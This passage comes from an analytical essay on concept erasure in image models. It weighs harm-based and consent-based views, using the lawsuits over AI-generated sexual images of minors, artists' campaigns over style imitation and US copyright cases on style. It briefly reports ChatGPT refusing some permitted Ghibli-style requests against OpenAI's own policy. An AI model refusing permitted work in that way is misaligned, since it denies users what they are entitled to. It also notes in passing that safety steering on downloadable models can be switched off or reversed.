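| Other, including religious figures and satire | Person depicted, believers | 1.64% | 2.08% |

OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so ordinary users would see unsafe pictures far less often. None of the table's differences between the two systems is statistically significant. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a test of 193 prompts and, if so, the apparent fourfold improvement is a drop from four unsafe pictures to one.

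The table has no row for copyright or artistic style. OpenAI may well have rules about both, as it did for living artists in DALL·E 3, but it does not report them as safety matters. That is roughly what the harm view would predict, since most imitations of a style do not endanger or humiliate anyone.

Very little of the protection against sexual pictures seems to come from the image model itself. For Sunburst, 89.1% of the sexual prompts ended in a block and only 10.4% in a harmless picture. For hate prompts, the figures were 11.9% and 87.7%. OpenAI can rely on blocking because it runs the model on its own computers, but developers of downloadable models can't.

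### The suit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

A lawsuit in California shows what is at stake without such protection. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026. In July, when xAI was renamed SpaceXAI, two more plaintiffs joined the suit and the group added Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The plaintiffs say that men they knew used the companies' models to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into sexual images, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). One alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph of her at about age 11, and that he traded such images online.

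The plaintiffs accuse the companies of negligence, defective design and producing child sexual abuse material, among other things. They want compensation and better safeguards. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, is bringing the case on behalf of everyone in the United States whose photographs as minors were used in this way, through Grok or apps built on Stability AI's models.

No trial has tested these allegations, and US law may not allow such claims. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, notes that the case may test a federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A supporter of the harm view would add that the injury is the same however the court rules on that point.

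The claims against Stability AI matter most for concept erasure, because its models are available for download. The plaintiffs allege that the company trained early versions on data known to contain abuse images, and that it dropped the stricter safeguards of version 2 because users disliked them. Stability AI calls any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong" and says it has robust safeguards in place.

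Some of the background doesn't depend on the complaint. Michigan Public cites a 2022 Verge report that Stability AI had filtered version 2's training data to limit the model's ability to make abuse images, and that one user called the change "censorship". It also cites research by scholars at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere, which found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of explicit content. This evidence fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't establish the company's motive.

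### Harm from combined concepts

A developer who wants to make it impossible for a model to produce sexual pictures of children has no obvious concept to erase. Models need to be able to draw children, and sexual pictures of adults are mostly lawful. The harm comes from combining the two, which a model may be able to do even if its training data contained no example of the combination.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) study this kind of problem in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*. They define it as follows:

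$$(\forall v_i \in V,\ F(v_i) = 1)\ \land\ F(G(V)) = 0$$

Here $V$ is a set of concepts, $G(V)$ is the picture a model makes by combining them, and $F$ is 1 for something safe and 0 for something unsafe. Each concept is safe alone, but the combined picture is unsafe. One example is a syringe with white powder, which suggests drug use.

The researchers collected 51 such pairs, wrote about 20,000 prompts and tested 13 models. The models that followed instructions most faithfully tended to produce more of the harmful combinations. Weaker models looked safer partly because they failed to draw both things at once. Concept erasure helped only with the combinations it covered, and it could damage the model's pictures of the safe concepts. Most of the pairs have nothing to do with sexual content, and the law limits direct testing for abuse images, so the results apply to those images only by analogy.

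The teenagers' lawyers go further, arguing in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that a model able to create sexualised images of adults "cannot be prevented from creating CSAM [child sexual abuse material] of minors". Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) quotes the same claim. The claim is too strong as a general statement, because a company that runs its own service can check images before anyone sees them. It is more plausible for models with downloadable weights, where no such check is guaranteed.

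The way these pictures are made supports the lawyers' point. The child's face comes from a photograph the user supplies, so it need not be in the model's training data. Erasing every celebrity's name would not protect a schoolgirl whose name the model never learned. The sexual content is the only part of the picture that an edit to the model's weights could realistically target.

### What to keep out of the training data

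The complaint also describes what the lawyers call industry standards for preventing abuse images, which they credit to child-safety organisations such as Thorn and INHOPE, technology companies, and public bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute. They say the standard for training data is to filter out both abuse images and sexual content in general. Removing abuse images alone is not enough if models can combine what they learn from separate pictures. OpenAI says it uses classifiers to reduce explicit material in its training data, including sexual content involving minors.

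This is removal, whereas concept erasure is suppression, and the difference matters to victims of abuse images. In another class action, survivors of child sexual abuse accuse xAI of training Grok on real images and videos of their abuse, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. If that is true, an edit that stopped Grok from making new sexual pictures would not answer their complaint, because xAI would still have trained it on the real ones.

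Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material, because their method can steer a model away from such material only if the model has learned what it looks like. However, when they tried the method on Stable Diffusion 2.0, filtering and steering together worked better than steering alone. Anyone who downloads a model can also switch the steering off, or reverse it so that the model produces mainly inappropriate pictures, a risk the researchers point out. The filtering standard therefore looks like better advice for downloadable models.

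### Whose idea of harm?

The main objection to the harm view is that any list of harms contains moral judgements on which people disagree. Schramowski and colleagues accept that their categories are "highly subjective". The terms their method steers away from include nudity, blood, suffering and weapons, all of which can appear in a painting of the Crucifixion. Illustrators need to show blood in first-aid manuals and nudity in anatomy textbooks and breast-screening leaflets, and art students learn to draw from nude models. The researchers' choice of terms was inspired by the content policies of products such as DALL·E, which are companies' rules for their customers. OpenAI's "other" category includes religious satire, which some believers find deeply hurtful and many other people consider an essential freedom. Even the pairs collected by Zhang and colleagues are open to dispute. One pair,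 a child and an arcade, is listed as suggesting underage gambling, but many parents would associate it with a birthday party.

This objection is hard to answer when the harm is to viewers. An adult who asks for a nude and gets one has not been harmed. Schramowski and colleagues offer their method in four strengths because a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. The weakest may leave nudity in an oil painting unchanged. They also urge anyone who uses the method to state openly what it suppresses, because others could use similar techniques for censorship. Editing a model's weights gives every user the same setting, so protecting viewers is a weak reason to do it.

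A setting does not protect the person depicted, because the user who would choose it is the one causing the injury. There is also much less moral disagreement about this harm, since hardly anyone defends sexual fakes of schoolchildren or colleagues. But if the only workable target is sexual content in general, preventing these fakes means erasing material whose value people dispute a great deal. Someone who cares about harm must also count the losses from that erasure, such as patients who may be worse informed because a clinic cannot illustrate a leaflet properly.

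The right balance probably depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts its own model can inspect the photographs users upload and the resulting images. It can block a fake nude and still allow an anatomical drawing, so it has less reason to erase nudity altogether. A company that publishes its model's weights can't make these checks. Broad erasure seems justified in that case, because artists and doctors can find nudes elsewhere, while a child shown in a fake nude has no comparable way to avoid the harm.

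Abusers can also switch to another model. According to her lawyer, police told the plaintiff whose stepfather used Grok that he chose it because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. If so, the safeguards on those other models worked, but he still made the pictures. Editing one model will therefore prevent fewer injuries than tests of that model suggest, unless other developers make similar changes.

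## The view that creators' consent should set the list

On the consent view, a developer would need an illustrator's permission to leave their style in a model, even if the illustrator kept getting work. A developer who cared only about harm could leave the style in without asking in that case.

In 2022, Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, learned that a stranger had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion (trained it a little further) on 32 of her pictures and published the result under her name. Baio (2022) reports in *Invasive Diffusion* that she found this invasive and would have refused permission. She didn't claim to have lost any work. She didn't think the pictures it generated looked much like hers, which frustrated her further because the tool carried her name.

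Someone who borrows a neighbour's bicycle without asking wrongs the owner, even if they bring it back undamaged. Mengert's complaint is of this kind, and neither copyright law nor a count of lost commissions fully accounts for it.

### The case artists make

Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films, made this case to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023). She told the senators that AI companies had "decided to neither ask for permission nor ask for forgiveness". In April 2022 she had found a website of AI-generated "studies" that imitated friends of hers by name. Nobody had asked these artists for permission, and the site's operators ignored requests to remove artists from it. She later found that LAION, the collection of captioned web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, contained nearly all her fine art.

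Ortiz says she does not oppose generative AI. She objects that companies took artists' work without consent, credit or compensation, and then encouraged customers to type the artists' names. In her written answers to the committee, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Karla Ortiz* (2023), she adds that the words "Karla Ortiz" mean something to a model only because it trained on her work. This is the strongest part of her case, because a company that sells pictures "by" Ortiz could not have made them without her and uses her name to sell them.

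The Authors Guild, the largest organisation of professional writers in the United States, made a similar complaint in comments to the U.S. Copyright Office, which quotes them. It wrote that authors spend years developing a voice and now find AI "appropriating a part of their personality". The Guild wants developers to get consent and pay for all training on copyrighted works. It also wants a new economic right over recognisable styles, because copyright law compares one work with another and a model can mimic an author's whole output without copying any single book.

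Artists' organisations have continued to campaign in 2026. In January, the Human Artistry Campaign, an American coalition, launched a protest against unlicensed training. It wants licensing and a right for creators to stay out of training, according to Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026). The same month, British groups including the Society of Authors and the Association of Illustrators published a report with five demands. London Freelance's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* lists "Consent first" at the top.

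Artists who like the technology often agree. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) places 41% of the creative workers it surveyed in a "pragmatic middle". In this group, 86% said AI had been positive for their work overall, and 92% said nobody should train AI on artists' work without consent. Campaigners also point to lost income, as reported in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026), but the argument from consent does not depend on it.

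### Training, name and manner

An artist can give or refuse consent to three things: training on their works, use of their name in prompts, and output that resembles their style. Erasure addresses some of these much better than others.

Erasure cannot honour a creator's refusal to have their work used for training, because training has already happened by the time anyone edits the model. Ortiz told the senators that making a large model forget particular works was practically impossible without destroying it and starting again. Only leaving the works out of training or removing them afterwards would respect her wishes. This limits what concept erasure can do for the 2026 campaigns, because most of their demands concern training.

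Names are much easier to deal with. A prompt-specific edit such as ESD-x weakens the link between a name and a style, and a company that hosts its own model can refuse the prompt. Mengert's case shows the value and the limits of removing a name. Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student who had not known her work before, made the tool and spent less than $2 on the training. When Baio told him that she was unhappy, Kalu took her name off the model within two minutes and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. This was a real concession, because Mengert had called the name "the biggest thing for me". But the model still made the same pictures, which still depended on her illustrations.

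Kalu said he first used her name because he didn't want to hide whose work he had trained on. He had a point, since Ortiz asks for credit as well as consent, and artists get no credit from a model that imitates them but doesn't respond to their names. An artist who cares most about credit could reasonably prefer to keep their name in the model.

An artist's style is the hardest of the three to erase. It calls for global erasure, which tends to damage similar styles, including those of artists who may be happy for the model to produce them. Honouring one painter's refusal can therefore override another's consent. Anyone with a few dozen pictures and a downloadable model can also teach the model the style again, as Kalu's two-dollar example suggests.

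The artist's claim is also weakest over style. Consent matters only for things over which a person has some authority. A novelist can refuse to lend out a manuscript but can't stop other people from writing unhappy endings. Artists plainly have authority over their works, at least where they own the rights, and over commercial use of their names. Those who argue for leaving style free deny that artists have authority over it. In her written answers, Ortiz distinguishes style in the sense of broad approaches, such as surrealism or fantasy art, from an individual artist's own way of working. She accepts that copyright protects neither, and the right she then claims is to stop companies from commercialising her name.

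### How Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working

Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, was one of the most imitated artists of 2022. Ortiz cites an estimate that people had used his name in prompts about 400,000 times by that December. He complained publicly that a search for his name turned up more AI pictures than his own work. In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer had much effect.

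Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* presents this as the company's response to Rutkowski's concerns. But the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said "there has been no specific filtering of artists here," as quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). He attributed the change to a new text encoder, the part that reads the prompt. Earlier versions used an encoder from OpenAI, whose training data, Mostaque said, had included many artists and celebrities. Version 2.0 used one trained on LAION's data, which did not include them in the same way, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

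Mostaque was talking to angry users and had a reason to deny taking something from them. But the encoder did change, which explains why so many artists' names became less effective in prompts at once, including those of dead artists who had made no request. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* reports that the artworks themselves stayed in the training data. Rutkowski got roughly what a prompt-specific edit would have given him, apparently by accident. The change also weakened the names of artists who enjoyed being popular in prompts.

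In 2023 a user called Lykon published a LoRA, a small add-on file that teaches a model something extra, to restore Rutkowski's style because his name had mostly stopped working in prompts. Lykon told reporters that "an accurate immortal depiction of his style" was in everyone's best interest, but offered to take the file down if Rutkowski asked.

### Refusals at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI can enforce DALL·E 3's rule against imitating living artists' styles without erasing anything from the model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes safeguards that act on the user's request, including refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that check the user's messages, and blocklists.

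OpenAI kept its living-artist rule when it built a new image generator into its GPT-4o model in March 2025. That week, social media users posted large numbers of family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style image as his profile picture. OpenAI said it blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles so that fans could make creative work, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, took the living-artist rule to mean that the trend was over. ChatGPT did still refuse some Ghibli requests on copyright grounds, apparently against OpenAI's policy.

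The distinction between an artist and a studio is hard to defend on grounds of consent. Hayao Miyazaki co-founded Ghibli and directed its best-known films. Under the rule, a user could not ask for his style by name but could ask for much the same look by naming his studio. In 2016 Miyazaki called some AI-generated work "creepy stuff" and said he would never want to use the technology in his own work. He said this years before anyone could type "Ghibli" into a generator, so he wasn't refusing this particular use, but it is even harder to read his remarks as permission.

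Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the looser rules by saying that employees of AI labs should not decide what people may create. Supporters of the legal view make a similar complaint, that companies have no mandate to decide. OpenAI did let public figures opt out of being depicted, which left the decision to them. It could have offered studios and artists the same choice.

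Microsoft's process came closer to that. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that, as of July 2024, living artists, celebrities and organisations could ask Microsoft to limit images associated with their names and brands. A studio could use this process, but the limits applied only on request.

It is less clear whether OpenAI still applies the living-artist rule in late 2026. Its description of the safeguards in ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, doesn't mention artists' styles, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the rule. The newer Images 2.5 builds on the same safeguards, according to its September system card, and those were developed from the ones in GPT-4o. The rule may well still apply, but the only statement of it that an artist can cite is from 2025.

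### Opt-out and opt-in

An opt-out rule lets developers use a creator's work until the creator objects, while an opt-in rule requires the creator's agreement first. Ortiz calls explicit opt-in "the only way forward". She argues that an opt-out wrongly puts the burden on creators, who would have to learn that a company had their pictures, then check every new model and update. Many don't have time for this, don't speak the language or aren't online. Other people also upload creators' work without asking them.

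According to Publishers Weekly, one dataset contained the cover of one picture book by the illustrator Chris Haughton 88 times. LAION's largest collection holds almost six billion images, and the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) calls opting out on that scale an insurmountable task. All 23 of the alliance's member organisations signed the October letter, which urges Australia not to adopt an opt-out for AI training. Britain proposed an opt-out but dropped it after fierce opposition.

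AI companies reply that nobody could negotiate licences for millions of works scraped from the open web. The Authors Guild (2023) considers this exaggerated, since organisations in many countries already license works collectively for large numbers of creators. It also proposes extended collective licensing for past uses, which typically covers creators who never joined the organisation unless they withdraw. The Guild firmly supports consent, but it would therefore accept something close to an opt-out for work that companies have already taken.

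The balance looks different for erasure than for training. A painter may have thousands of pictures online but usually works under one name. Sending that name to a developer takes a minute, and the fastest edits to a model take seconds. Opt-out therefore works tolerably well for names, and it would work better if developers shared a single register so that artists did not have to write to each one. The main problem is that some artists never hear that they can opt out.

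Opt-in is almost impossible to carry out by erasure, because the developer would have to erase every artist who had not agreed, including artists it had never heard of. A company that hosts its model could get the same result by blocking prompts that name any artist not on an approved list. For a downloadable model, the only real opt-in is to train on licensed or public-domain pictures from the start. OpenAI's living-artist rule presumes refusal, as opt-in does, but OpenAI has not described any way for a living artist to give permission.

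### Who can say yes?

Mengert could not have given Kalu permission even if she had wanted to, because she had drawn many of the 32 pictures for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, which owned them. Those clients could have agreed to training on their pictures without consulting her, and the model would still have imitated her style.

The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), issued in October with several writers' and creative organisations, blurs this distinction. Signatories promise to seek creators' consent before training a model on their work or making a new work from it. They also promise not to put existing work into generative systems without permission from "the rightsholder", who is often a publisher. Musicians have the same worry about record labels. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton,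 2026) reports that a coalition of artists' groups wants AI deals made with artists and songwriters, "not imposed on them".

On this view, consent through the small print of an old contract is not much better than no consent. Adobe says it trained its image generator, Firefly, on Adobe Stock pictures, openly licensed material and works out of copyright. Ortiz cites reports that the photographers and illustrators who supplied Adobe Stock never got a chance to refuse. If so, Adobe may have had a licence, but many contributors had agreed only to sell their pictures, not to have them used to train a competitor.

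One solution is to let the type of material determine whose consent is needed. Whoever owns the pictures can license training on them, ideally with the creator's agreement. A name belongs to whoever bears it, so Mengert should be able to have "Hollie Mengert" erased even if Disney objects, and Ghibli should be able to do the same for "Studio Ghibli". This does not settle who controls a studio's look, to which hundreds of animators may have contributed.

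The U.S. Copyright Office's advice on digital replicas is a useful analogy for requests from estates. The Office recommends that people be able to license their likeness but never sign it away outright, and that any protection after death last only for a limited time. Under a similar rule for erasure, the heirs of Thomas Kinkade, who died in 2012, could ask a developer to erase his name, but nobody could ask for Rembrandt's to be erased. OpenAI's rule ends protection earlier, at the artist's death.

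Organisations can speak for large groups, though not always reliably. The Society of Authors launched its charter on 14 October 2026 but withdrew a week later to listen to members' concerns, according to Davis's (2026) update to the *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries*. Some professional artists want to use generative AI and felt left out of the debate. In *Artists Using Generative AI*, Timm, Dadabots and colleagues asked the Copyright Office to hear from these artists as well. A guild that refused consent on behalf of all its members would also be refusing for members who want to use the technology.

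A traditional craft may have no one who can consent on its behalf. Thousands of people may practise a regional style of weaving whose originators died centuries ago. A council might speak for them, if one exists and the weavers accept it, but some weavers may want models to generate their patterns so that more buyers learn about them. A developer can cautiously treat a living painter's silence as a refusal, but it is unclear whose silence would count for a craft.

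### Adobe's proposal

In 2023 Adobe asked Congress to pass a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right Act, or FAIR Act. As the U.S. Copyright Office summarises it, the act would let artists sue anyone who intentionally imitates their "unique personal style or likeness" with AI tools for commercial gain.

Each condition excludes some cases. The imitation must be intentional, so an illustrator whose AI-assisted pictures happen to resemble Ortiz's would not be liable. A fan who makes a Ghibli-style portrait for the family album would not be liable either, because there is no commercial gain. The word "unique" seems meant to exclude broad approaches such as fantasy art, much as Ortiz's distinction does, although a court would still have to decide where one artist's personal style ends.

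The proposal covers less than artists want because it addresses imitation and would not require consent to training. That suits Adobe, which sells an image generator and would rather have the people who misuse such tools held liable. The proposal would also be hard to turn into an erasure list because, like most law, it applies to what a user does. A developer could still treat a request from an artist with a distinctive style as a reason to erase the artist's name, since typing the name is the easiest way to imitate that style on purpose.

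### Artists have always imitated one another

Painters learn by copying other painters, and they rarely ask permission. If a student may work in Ortiz's style, it isn't obvious why a company may not train a model to do the same.

Ortiz answers that the comparison is false. She argues that people bring their own problems, knowledge and lives to a picture, while a model only reproduces patterns from its training data. She goes too far when she says that a model cannot create anything it has not seen, because image models can combine things that never appeared together in training. The Authors Guild points out that someone has usually paid for the books people learn from. This argument helps novelists more than illustrators, whose pictures anyone can study online for free.

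Both also argue from scale. Few people can imitate an artist convincingly, and those who can need years of practice, while a model does it for everyone at once. Artists came to tolerate free imitation when it was slow and difficult, so they need not tolerate it from a model. This is a good argument, but it is about consequences, so it would not apply to a model that only ever made ten pictures.

A better answer comes from Ortiz's own remark that she learned from other artists and hopes others will learn from her. She is giving permission to fellow artists, who will be imitated in their turn. That permission does not extend to companies that build image generators.

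But art students, unlike the neighbours, never needed permission to imitate an artist's style. If Ortiz disliked a particular student, she could not forbid that student to paint like her, and few artists would want anyone to have that power. To claim it over a model, she needs a further reason. The most likely one is the scale at which a model can imitate her, which brings the argument back to harm. Names are different, because the student was never free to sell the pictures as Karla Ortiz's, and artists could object to that before AI.

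## Whether copyright ever protects a style

An art student can paint like Karla Ortiz without her permission because copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. American courts usually treat an artist's style as an idea, but *Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) finds that the federal courts that have considered the question have split about evenly. This matters for concept erasure because researchers often name "copyrighted artistic styles" as their target. If copyright never protects a style, they have little legal reason to erase one.

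### Ideas, expression and substantial similarity

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even when it appears in a copyrighted work. The rule goes back to *Baker v. Selden*, an 1879 Supreme Court case in which the owner of a book on bookkeeping tried to stop others from using the method it described. The Court refused, because exclusive control of a method requires a patent. It gave the example of a book on perspective, whose copyright would not give the writer an exclusive right to draw in perspective, even if nobody had ever drawn that way before.

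Courts are cautious about protecting style largely because of how copyright differs from patents. An inventor has to convince an examiner that the invention is new, and the patent then lasts twenty years. Copyright needs no examination and lasts far longer. If it covered ways of painting, the first Impressionist could have prevented everyone else for generations from using short dabs of bright colour.

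It is much harder to say where an idea stops and expression starts. Judge Learned Hand tried to draw the line for plays in 1930 and concluded that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can". Descriptions of a plot can range from a list of every twist to "star-crossed lovers", and at some point they become too general for anyone to own. In 2005, Judge Lewis Kaplan heard a photographer's claim that a brewery had hired someone else to restage his picture. Kaplan doubted that the distinction worked for visual art at all, because part of an artist's idea is to show a particular subject in a particular way.

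An artist who sues has to prove that the defendant copied the work and that the copy took too much of its protected expression. Courts decide the second point by asking whether the two works are substantially similar. Courts in the western states first compare specific features that a lawyer or expert can list, then ask whether an ordinary person would find the works similar overall. Courts in New York use experts to help decide whether copying took place, but leave lay observers to judge whether the defendant took too much.

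Sobel (2024) argues in *Elements of Style* that style fits these tests badly. Viewers recognise a style as a whole, often without being able to explain why. A judge who breaks it into parts is likely to find only techniques that anyone may use, even if their combined effect is original.

### What the defendants copied

The best-known ruling for an artist concerns Saul Steinberg's cover for *The New Yorker* of 29 March 1976. It shows a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, with the rest of the world squeezed into strips beyond the Hudson River. Columbia Pictures advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that shows the view east, across the Atlantic and a tiny Europe to Moscow. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1987), Judge Stanton ruled for Steinberg on the copying claim without a trial. He found a "striking stylistic relationship" between the pictures and called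 style "one ingredient of 'expression'".

Lawyers still quote that phrase, but most of Stanton's reasoning is about details. Columbia's art director had bought Steinberg's poster and told the illustrator to use it. Both pictures show the view down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues before it reaches the river, although most of New York's cross streets are one-way. The water towers, the cars and the red sign above a parking lot in one picture are easy to mistake for those in the other. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so Columbia couldn't argue that both artists had drawn the same real ones. The illustrator also reproduced errors in Steinberg's shadows. Everyone agreed that Columbia was free to use the idea of a self-centred map of the world. But the pictures had so much else in common that Steinberg would probably have won even if the judge had never mentioned style.

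Fifteen years earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had treated style as an idea in *Dave Grossman Designs, Inc. v. Bortin* (1972). A company owned the copyright in ten statues of children by the sculptor Ann Entis and accused a competitor of copying the "dominant features" they shared. The competitor argued that the copyrights were invalid because Entis had given those features away by writing magazine articles on how to sculpt children's faces in this style. The judge rejected this because the copyrights covered ten particular statues, not the features they had in common. By the same reasoning, the judge explained, Picasso might have a copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but any artist could paint three women in the Cubist manner as long as they did not substantially copy his picture.

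Lawyers also cite two cases about writing. In *Whitehead v. CBS/Viacom* (2004), one of the plaintiff's plays brought Marilyn Monroe back from the dead to revisit her life, while the defendants' drama had no such fantasy. According to Litwak (2004), the judge decided that no reasonable jury could find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel". The judge also wrote that copyright does not protect a writing style on its own, but accepted that similar styles can add to the overall similarity between works. In *Douglas v. Osteen* (2009), a federal appeals court also denied protection to a "particular writing style or literary method", but its opinion does not bind later courts.

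In the most recent of these disputes, the retailer Aritzia put sculptures similar to Tangle's in its shop windows. Tangle owns copyrights in seven sculptures, each made of 17 or 18 identical curved tubes that anyone can twist into new shapes, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Tangle, Inc. v. Aritzia, Inc.* Aritzia argued that Tangle was trying to monopolise the idea of sculptures made from interlocking tubes, as recorded in the 2023 district court order, available from Justia. Tangle said in the same case that it was claiming a combination of choices, eighteen right-angled curves in pink chrome.

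The district judge sided with Aritzia. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *A New Twist on Copyrightability* quotes the judge's complaint that Tangle wanted the court "to pin jelly to the wall" and sought "to copyright a particular style". In January 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal of the copyright claim in *Tangle, Inc. v. Aritzia, Inc.* (2025). Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyright in Motion* explains that it was enough for Tangle to have alleged that the sculptures had the same number of segments, of the same shape and size, which turned in the same way at every joint. The appeals court did not decide whether Aritzia had infringed, but it found that features the district judge had dismissed as a style were specific enough to support a claim.

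The painter Maya Hayuk sued Starbucks over advertisements that used overlapping rays of bright colour, much as her paintings do. She alleged that the company's advertising agency had first asked her to work on the campaign and that she had declined. She claimed that Starbucks had taken the "core" of her work, but not that any advertisement closely copied a particular painting. In 2016 a New York court dismissed the claim because that core consisted of concepts and methods, which nobody can own.

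Buccafusco finds an even split in what judges have written about style, but the cases themselves follow a more consistent pattern. Artists tend to do well when they can match details in the defendant's work to details in a work of their own. A 1987 ruling from Minnesota comes closer to protecting style by itself. An advertising firm had made eyewear commercials with rapid cuts and close-ups similar to those in another producer's newspaper commercials. Although the scripts were very different, the judge treated the montage style, camera angles and framing as expression. But both sets of commercials starred the same actress, and the judge also counted her hairstyle, jewellery and make-up.

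### Sobel's argument

The slogan "you can't copyright style" is wrong as a description of the law, according to Sobel. His argument has five premises:

1. People use "style" for a whole genre, such as pointillism, for one artist's manner and for the look of a single picture.
2. In the narrower senses, a style is the combined effect of many choices, such as line, colour, lettering and viewpoint.
3. Copyright can protect an original combination of elements that nobody could own separately.
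4. A copy can infringe without being exact, and courts have counted similar style as evidence of infringement.
5. Courts sometimes protect expression that is spread across several works.

He concludes that copyright sometimes protects part of what people call style. He describes what courts do without endorsing it.

The first four premises are hard to dispute. One appeals court upheld a verdict based on five musical elements that anyone could use individually but not in combination, and the court in *Steinberg* applied similar reasoning to a picture. These decisions support protecting the style of a particular work, which is enough to stop a near-copy.

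Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, compares artistic style to architecture. US law protects the overall form of a building and the arrangement of its elements, but not standard features such as arches. Yi suggests treating Van Gogh's combination of swirling brushstrokes and vivid colour in the same way. But an architect's copyright covers the design of one building and does not stop other people from designing new buildings in that architect's style. The comparison therefore supports protecting *The Starry Night* better than it supports protecting Van Gogh's style.

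Most disputes about image generators depend on the fifth premise. The pictures from the model trained on Hollie Mengert's work share a general look with her illustrations but differ from each of them in composition. To win a claim based on style, she would need a court to consider her illustrations as a group.

Courts have occasionally combined several works for comparison. One compared a quiz book of 643 questions about the television series *Seinfeld* with 84 episodes taken together. Another compared an encyclopedia of the Harry Potter world with all seven novels. However, both cases involved continuing stories or series. Sobel concedes that courts hesitate to combine works outside cases about fictional characters. He adds that the rulings against combining an artist's works come from trial courts, and that no appeals court has confirmed them in a binding opinion.

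Pamela Samuelson objects to this step because she thinks a style people can identify only from several works is too abstract to protect. To find what 500 paintings share, a viewer has to ignore everything particular to each one, such as a face, a harbour or the placing of the trees. What remains will usually be general, and therefore an idea rather than protected expression. She also has doubts about protecting even the stylistic features of a single work, but that view is harder to reconcile with *Steinberg*.

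Sobel answers that the number of works is a poor measure of abstraction. He imagines a painter who has sold 500 portraits separately. An AI-generated portrait in her style is not substantially similar to any one of them, so it doesn't infringe. But if she also published all 500 in a coffee-table book, and a jury could find the same AI portrait substantially similar to the book as a whole, the portrait would infringe, although she had only changed how she packaged her paintings. The example shows that a rule about single works can produce odd results. However, it assumes that a jury could reasonably find a new portrait substantially similar to a book of 500 others, which Samuelson would deny. Sobel acknowledges that such similarity might be rare in practice.

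Protecting style would also raise a problem of ownership, because artists often sell their copyrights one work at a time. In a 1978 case, a wildlife painter sold the copyright in a picture of cardinals and later painted a very similar one. The buyer of the copyright objected, but the court found no infringement. Buccafusco points out that if copyright covered the style common to an artist's works, it would be unclear whether the artist or the buyer owned that style. The artist might even need permission to go on painting in the same way. He adds that courts which protect a recognisable style give famous artists broader rights than unknown ones, even though copyright attaches to works rather than reputations.

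Sobel proposes that courts find infringement only where the defendant has copied both the style and the subject of a particular work. Under this rule, an artist who paints his home town in the style of an older painter who never painted it does not infringe, whether he uses a brush or an image generator. This is not current law, but it fits most of the outcomes above. Columbia, for example, copied Steinberg's street as well as his drawing style. On the evidence so far, Sobel is right that the slogan is too simple, but a court would have to go well beyond the existing style cases to protect an artist's style in pictures of new subjects.

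### Why characters are different

Copyright can protect a character across many works, which looks at first like the protection that courts refuse to give styles. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a federal appeals court held that DC Comics had a copyright in the Batmobile, Batman's car. A character qualifies under that court's test if it meets three conditions:

- It has physical as well as conceptual qualities.
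- It is clearly enough defined that people recognise it as the same character wherever it appears.
- It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression, so a stock figure does not qualify.

The court protected the Batmobile even though its appearance had changed repeatedly over decades of comics, television and film, because a character needs consistent traits but not a consistent appearance. This separates the character from the way it is drawn. An oil painting of Batman in the style of Rembrandt still shows Batman, while a picture of a dentist in the style of a Batman comic need not contain anything that DC Comics owns. Other artists lose little if they can't use one specific character, but the owner of a way of drawing could control an unlimited number of pictures that nobody has yet made, because it can be applied to any subject.

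Courts can define a character so loosely that this difference disappears. In 1995 a California court stopped Honda from showing a car commercial with a suave, dinner-jacketed hero, a beautiful companion and a grotesque villain. The studio that sued owned sixteen James Bond films, and the court drew Bond's traits from all of them. Sobel thinks the decision was wrong because the commercial mostly reminded viewers of Bond without copying much expression. Buccafusco notes that the studio did not own two other Bond films with a similar style, which makes it hard to say who would own the style of Bond films.

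### The Copyright Office's conclusion

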